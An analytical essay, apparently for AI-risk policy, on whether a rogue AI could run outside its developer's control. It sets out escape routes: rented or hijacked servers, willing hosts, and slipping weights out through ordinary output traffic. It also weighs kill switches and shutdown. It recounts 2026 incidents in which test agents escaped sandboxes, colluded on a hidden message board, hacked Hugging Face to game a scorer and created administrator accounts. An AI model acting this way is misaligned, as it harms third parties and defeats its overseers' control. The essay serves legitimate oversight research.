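An AI could avoid renting servers by paying for access to a model that a company already runs. *Signals in the Noise* discusses this possibility and notes that such access is currently available under a pseudonym. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives a price of $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ten sessions each writing 27 tokens a second around the clock would cost about $230 a day, plus a charge for prompts, compared with $430 to $1,300 a day for a rented server.

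This weakens the first premise considerably, because the AI then needs no hardware of its own and no weights. It also gives the provider more control, since the provider chooses the model, can see the requests and can close the account. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) considers traces in infrastructure, such as unusual patterns of requests and bills, the most promising way to detect an AI out of control, if investigators can get the data.

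### Machines used without permission

An AI that broke into other people's computers would pay nothing for hardware, but it would be limited to the machines it found. Most computers can't run a model this large on their own, and linking many home machines over the internet gives very slow answers. The AI would need access to data-center accelerators that already have fast connections between them.

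Many of those are older chips. The next table assumes that the AI finds H100s in groups of 32, each with room for about a dozen agents. The last column shows what the owners could have charged for those machines at Hyperstack's price.

| Sessions | H100s | Server power | Rental value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 40 kW | $0.6 million |
| 1,000 | about 2,700 | 3.4 MW | $47 million |
| 100,000 | about 267,000 | 330 MW | $4.7 billion |

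The largest deployment would take about 6 percent of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia had sold by October 2025. It would also be slow. Spheron cites a test on 32 H100s in which one session ran at 5.8 tokens a second and four sessions ran at a combined 14. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 chip processed 169 times as many tokens as an H200 when each user received 107 tokens a second. The gap is probably smaller at lower speeds, where older chips can serve more sessions at once.

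Even on new chips, Kimi K3 is hard to hide from the machine's owner. Its weights fill at least 195 GB of each B300's 288 GB, so the model could not share a server with most other large workloads. The owner's jobs would slow down, fail or have nowhere to run. An idle server would be a better target, but these chips are scarce and seldom stay idle for long.

The reassuring argument is strongest here. Ten sessions might survive for a while on an unwatched server, but a hundred thousand would require many owners to overlook the loss of machines that rent for billions of dollars a year.

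*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* tested smaller models that need only one or two data-center GPUs, and the smaller of these could run on gaming cards. According to the paper, the most capable models may need specialized infrastructure and substantially more hardware, so its result provides little evidence about where a frontier model could run.

### A willing host

A company or state might run the AI on purpose, because it wanted the AI's help or did not believe the AI was dangerous. Such a host could use the hardware in the first table, and running costs would be modest. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for 100,000 sessions, including cooling, would cost $33 million to $39 million a year, compared with $680 million for the GPUs.

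Many possible hosts already own enough chips, so concentrated ownership gives no protection if one of those owners hosts the AI. The 2,000 servers would use about 2 percent as much power as Colossus 2. Huawei's data center in Horinger could hold around 6,500 replicas if the software supports its chips, and each replica would need to run only 16 sessions.

Outsiders could see a large site but would struggle to prove which model it was running. In an exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, a report from the US research organization RAND, participants played a committee advising the president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible before shaping an international response. If investigators traced such an attack to another state's data center, the United States could not simply order a cloud company to close an account.

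Private owners may hesitate too. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies are reluctant to switch off data centers that earn them money.

The host, however, keeps physical control of the machines. It can limit the AI's hardware or turn the AI off if it notices the need and is willing to act. The AI therefore still depends on the host, even though it has escaped its developer.

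### Getting the weights out

In all of these cases except paid access to another model, someone has to bring the weights to the new machines. If they are secret, this means copying them out of the developer's data center first. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB would take the following times:

| Outgoing speed | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 21 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 3.5 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 35 hours |
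| 1 megabit a second | 145 days |

Size is therefore an obstacle only where the operator limits or watches outgoing traffic. A compressed version would be quicker to copy but would lose some quality. The compressed 594 GB version of Kimi K3 would take 1.3 hours to copy at 1 gigabit a second.

Text takes up so little bandwidth that an operator could set a very low limit on one server's outgoing traffic. The B300 server in Openzeka's test generated about 56 kilobits of text a second, and sending out the weights at that speed would take seven years. But 10,000 such servers send out about 0.6 gigabits a second in ordinary answers, and at that speed the weights could be sent out in about six hours. Limiting a large site's total traffic would therefore do little to keep the weights from leaving, and operators would have to control each server's output or check what was being sent.

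*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank IAPS, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation. It also warns that a state that stole the weights could easily use them. That seems right for a state with its own data centers, but less so for a thief who would have to rent data center capacity.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a stricter design that divides a facility into parts connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components and the rules for moving data between the parts. The aim is to protect models from the most capable state attackers.

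RAND says operators could build such sites now with proven technology. But the sites would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor fit for an ordinary chatbot or an agent that browses the web. The design is meant to stop human attackers, though the same barriers should make it harder for a model to send out its own weights.

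### When the weights are already public

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so nobody has to steal one. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. The average gap on its capabilities index was similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it had widened slightly since October 2025.

That measurement came before Kimi K3, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index at its release, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in the autumn, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in early November that anyone could download it. In Moonshot AI's own tests, it came close to the leading closed models in several areas.

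Moonshot tried to make the new model less dangerous. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data before releasing the weights. According to Metro Libre, the released model solved 81 percent of the problems on one security test, compared with 90.5 percent for an unrestricted version. Much of the ability evidently remained, and the license allows users to train the model further.

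Even when a model's weights are public, running it still requires finding hardware. Taboga notes that Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions to Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its serving capacity. If a company with paying customers and a famous product couldn't get enough chips quickly, an AI in hiding would presumably find it harder.

### Studies of replication

Researchers have studied for several years whether an AI could keep itself running without people. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, for the idea that AI systems could acquire computing resources, copy their weights to new servers and adapt to shutdown attempts. Researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation.

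*The Closing Window* says it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster that nobody monitors, because frontier models are small relative to the world's hardware. If the model's developer released the weights, stopping people from using them could become effectively impossible. The paper adds that an AI could spread widely and still be far from able to cause large-scale harm.

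The server counts above support its claim about a single cluster. They don't show that an AI could run the many clusters it would need for 100,000 sessions without being noticed.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that models could carry out the steps of replication in a test environment, and it reports that frontier agents have attempted to copy themselves in other controlled evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models for replication skills. Success in such a test shows that a model has certain skills, but not that it could pay for servers month after month while their owners and the police were looking for it.

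### Stopping an AI that has spread

If an AI runs on one known server, the provider can shut that server down. Stopping the AI would be harder if it ran in many places at once, especially if investigators didn't know all of them.

For RAND, Vermeer assessed technical measures that the United States could take alone against a rogue AI, at short notice and with global reach. These included an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth, a shutdown of parts of the internet, and a specialized AI that would hunt the rogue one. Vermeer concluded that each had significant limitations and risks. The first two would harm a great many people unconnected to the AI.

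The study excluded local and nontechnical measures, such as asking a cloud company to stop a customer's machines. Those measures are more practical than the ones it covered when a model needs whole servers of recent accelerators. The records of cloud companies and chip makers may not lead investigators to every server, but they provide starting points that would not exist if the AI could run at full speed on any laptop.

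Speed would matter in such a search. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It also finds no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response, so a cloud company that found something strange might not know whether to treat it as an emergency.

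In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. He argues that in the impossible cases, society has to invest beforehand in making itself harder to attack. A Kimi K3-sized AI on rented or stolen machines looks more like a costly case, because people could still find and disconnect the hardware. If a determined state hosted the AI, regaining control could come much closer to impossible.

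### Whether a few sessions are enough

The main disagreement is about how much hardware an AI would need to do serious harm. Ten sessions would not be enough to outproduce companies, build its own industry or win a war. A session at 27 tokens a second writes about 2.3 million tokens a day, and hard problems can take a great many tokens. GovAI expects the same hardware to support fewer copies of each model if performance depends on more computing at the time of use. An AI with stolen chips would then fall further behind data center owners.

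But some kinds of harm don't depend on outproducing anyone. A successful attack on an important computer system, or help with a biological weapon, might take only one very capable agent. GovAI hopes that defenders with larger models can find and repair weaknesses first, but it acknowledges that biotechnology may greatly favor the attacker. Defenders running 2 million sessions in that field may not be able to offset an attacker running ten.

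Slow hardware wouldn't prevent an attack in such cases either. At the speeds measured on a B300 server, an agent could take a hundred typical coding steps in minutes, and the slower Mac cluster would need half an hour. An attacker with weeks to prepare could accept much longer delays. The remaining obstacle is whether the model is capable enough, which the number of chips doesn't determine.

The concentration of hardware in large data centers is therefore reassuring if an AI needs to run at scale and has no powerful host, but much less so if it could do its damage from one server.

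An AI could also start with one server and reach 2,000 by doubling its hardware 11 times. The early doublings add only a few servers each and might look like the growth of an ordinary startup. The last one adds 1,000 servers, with GPUs worth $340 million, in a market where large buyers are already competing for chips. The best chance to stop the AI with little effort comes between these stages, when it is a large enough customer to be worth checking but still depends on suppliers who can refuse to serve it.

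## An AI that runs on its developer's hardware

An AI that stays in its developer's data center doesn't need to find chips, copy its weights or pay rent. It can also run far more sessions there than it could on rented or stolen machines. Misbehavior inside the data center doesn't change the building or the electricity bill, so observers can't detect it from outside. The concentration of hardware then helps only if the operator notices the problem and stops the machines. In 2026, OpenAI was slow to notice one such problem, but both OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they could stop large workloads.

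### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model ran as many agents, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) that should have kept it off the internet and apart from the other agents.

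METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents got around this isolation and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents reached some of its production systems and copied a limited amount of private data.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes the investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research. The agents most often joined the attack to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, which an AI trying to survive would be unlikely to do. The incident is therefore better evidence about how operators detect and stop agents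 than about how an AI would resist being shut down.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to a test run; they advise that it can continue |
| July 4–5 | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI takes the affected software offline |
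| July 7 | Security tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |
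| July 23 | Staff report that all work with this family of models has stopped |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds one more version of the model and shuts it down |

### Why it took so long to notice

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It contained what it called an attack "by an autonomous AI agent" without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected.

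Monitoring power use would not have helped OpenAI find the agents. If the research model needs about as much hardware as Kimi K3, 1,200 agents fit on 24 eight-GPU servers. These servers draw at most 350 kW, about 0.02 percent of the power capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. An operator can notice agents on this scale only by checking what they do.

OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs with software that scans the reasoning models write down before they act, but it didn't use this software on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Greenblatt notes that the outside investigation did not cover safeguards or check OpenAI's report.

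OpenAI's staff had already seen some of the signs, so better software would not have solved the whole problem. The leaders who handled the July outage did not have the same information as the team that saw the message board in May, and so did not understand what the agents were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and containment.

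Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations, which it reported on July 30, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In September, Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google may have known earlier, so this case is better evidence about disclosure than about detection. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

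### Finding every running model

OpenAI blocked the test within a day of linking its agents to the attack, but stopping the model everywhere took longer. Six days after staff had reported the whole model family shut down, they found another version they had missed, still running on the company's own machines with little traffic.

The agents had also gained some control over those machines. On July 19 they obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and the next day responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. An AI could use such access to keep running by hiding or restarting itself.

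OpenAI has since given staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most severe kind is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity. The company eventually wants software to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person, but IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the possibility that agents that can break out of a sandbox might also be able to disable the shutdown software.

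Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes testing this in advance with "stand-down drills". An organization would order a group of agents to stop, then check that they had lost access to every system and had stopped acting. The drill has to involve groups because tests of single agents can miss what agents do together, as they did in July.

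### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced two pauses in the second half of the year. Several affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

| Company | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run |
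| Anthropic, summer | Some reinforcement learning | Temporary |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced November 30 | The start of training for its next model, and general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training |

The first pause, by OpenAI, followed the Hugging Face attack. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays". Anthropic's summer pause came after its agents had acted on the internet without permission during tests (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safety rules were followed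 (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the pause to September 2, but it lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, so it must have begun around September 20. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and the company fixed the weaknesses they had used. It now bars internet access when it trains frontier models. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's systems.

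Anthropic's latest pause is different because no incident prompted it. In a November 30 essay, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its models' weights.

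The pauses show that the leaders of one company can stop very large workloads within days, without a court order or anyone else's agreement. OpenAI's September decision covered internal inference as well as training, so it also stopped internal use of finished models. But none of the pauses switched off a service that customers were using. The companies could keep selling their existing models while they repaired their systems, which made the decision to pause much easier.

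### What it would cost to switch off a service

Turning the machines off does little lasting damage. An operator can reload a model like Kimi K3 in minutes and rebuild its sessions from their saved text. The harm comes from what the company and its customers lose until the model is running again.

At the rental prices given earlier, idling the inference hardware OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would waste $19 million to $25 million a day. That figure excludes lost sales and refunds, and OpenAI has added hardware since.

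Customers could lose more than the developer. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that businesses' work could be disrupted overnight. Large companies can afford to use several models, while smaller ones are more likely to depend on one. IT Brew also expects trouble for critical services that use AI. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) points out that power grids and financial systems are highly interconnected. A failure in one service could therefore spread to others.

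An operator could reduce this harm by loading an older model on the same chips. Customers would get worse answers for a while, but their software would mostly keep working. This is safe only if the fault is in the new model itself. If the AI has gained control of the servers, the operator has to stop the servers too.

Competition gives a developer another reason to hesitate before switching off its model. Amodei calls a complete stop to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new model to help develop the next one, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on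 November 19, and its share price later fell below the offer price. If delaying a model with no customers is this hard, switching off one that earns most of a company's revenue would be harder.

### If the operator doesn't act

A government might then try to cut the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a study from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do this quickly. A power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on hardware that officials can identify, which describes an AI on its developer's machines fairly well.

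Even then, cutting grid power might not work. In two recent events, data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Colossus 2 has its own gas plant nearby. If a company refuses to act, Colgan and colleagues consider going to court the realistic option and cutting grid power a weak fallback at best. They also criticize current proposals for addressing who should decide on a shutdown but neglecting how to carry it out.

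The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would require leading developers to be able to halt their systems and would authorize the Department of Homeland Security to order a shutdown. The bill had stalled by September, when California's governor told a panel of experts to consider a similar requirement.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that emergency shutdown systems are already common in refineries and chemical plants. Critics object that AI is much harder to switch off because it runs in many data centers, and even on laptops and phones. This is a good objection to a switch for all AI, but a weaker one to a switch for a single model with trillions of parameters. Such a model needs whole servers, and its developer should know where they are. The version that OpenAI overlooked until July 29 shows that the developer's records also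 have to be complete.

Many developers rent their hardware, so the owner of the data center could in principle disconnect them. But the owner usually knows less than the developer about what the models are doing, and it would be cutting off one of its largest customers.

### Few people to persuade

Supporters of oversight see an advantage in having so few operators. GovAI's case for overseeing the largest users of computing power depends on there being few of them, and the Kill Switch Act similarly targets the leading developers. The 2026 pauses are the best evidence for this view. If a few companies run the most capable models, their leaders can talk to each other and stop the models with a few decisions. After Amodei called for a slowdown in a September essay, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google's AI laboratory expressed rare agreement, though agreeing with an essay is much easier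 than stopping a service. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the idea.

Staff at these companies can also influence what happens. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns. A large developer has many employees who could notice a problem, though in July the warnings did not reach the people who needed them.

### One operator, many agents

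The same concentration means that a single failure can affect a great deal of hardware. The US standards agency NIST describes the technical side of this in a July draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. In their model of an AI data center, a gateway acts as a "centralized control point" for requests from outside, and a separate management area handles monitoring and administration. They list several threats:

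- Attackers could steal models or corrupt training data.
- A program could break out of its virtual machine and reach the hardware it shares with other customers.
- A flood of demanding requests could slow the service or shut it down.

The draft covers security within a data center and doesn't address how many companies own data centers. But if one operator uses the same gateway or management software at all its sites, a flaw in that software could expose all of them. OpenAI's July incident had a similar cause on a smaller scale, because the agents communicated through software shared by many test environments that were supposed to be separate. Guo and Tomlinson leave power, cooling and staff to a separate project, so their list of threats is incomplete even for a single site.

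An operator's own leaders could misuse the hardware without having to break in. Whoever controls OpenAI's inference hardware could direct roughly 2 million agents, if they all ran a model the size of Kimi K3. A project that large would normally need many people, some of whom might refuse or tell the public. Amodei warns of a related risk, that an authoritarian government that controlled the most capable AI could use it against others. A power to order shutdowns also gives more control to whoever holds it.

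The July incident gives only limited reason to rely on agents to refuse harmful orders. Some agents declined to join the attack because they considered it unethical. One hesitated, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as permission. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. That could help against an intruder or a misbehaving agent, but an order from the company's own leaders would look authorized.

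Outside evaluators could make accidents and misuse harder to hide. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR independently assess its models and safety practices. METR can report what it finds, but Anthropic still decides whether to switch anything off.
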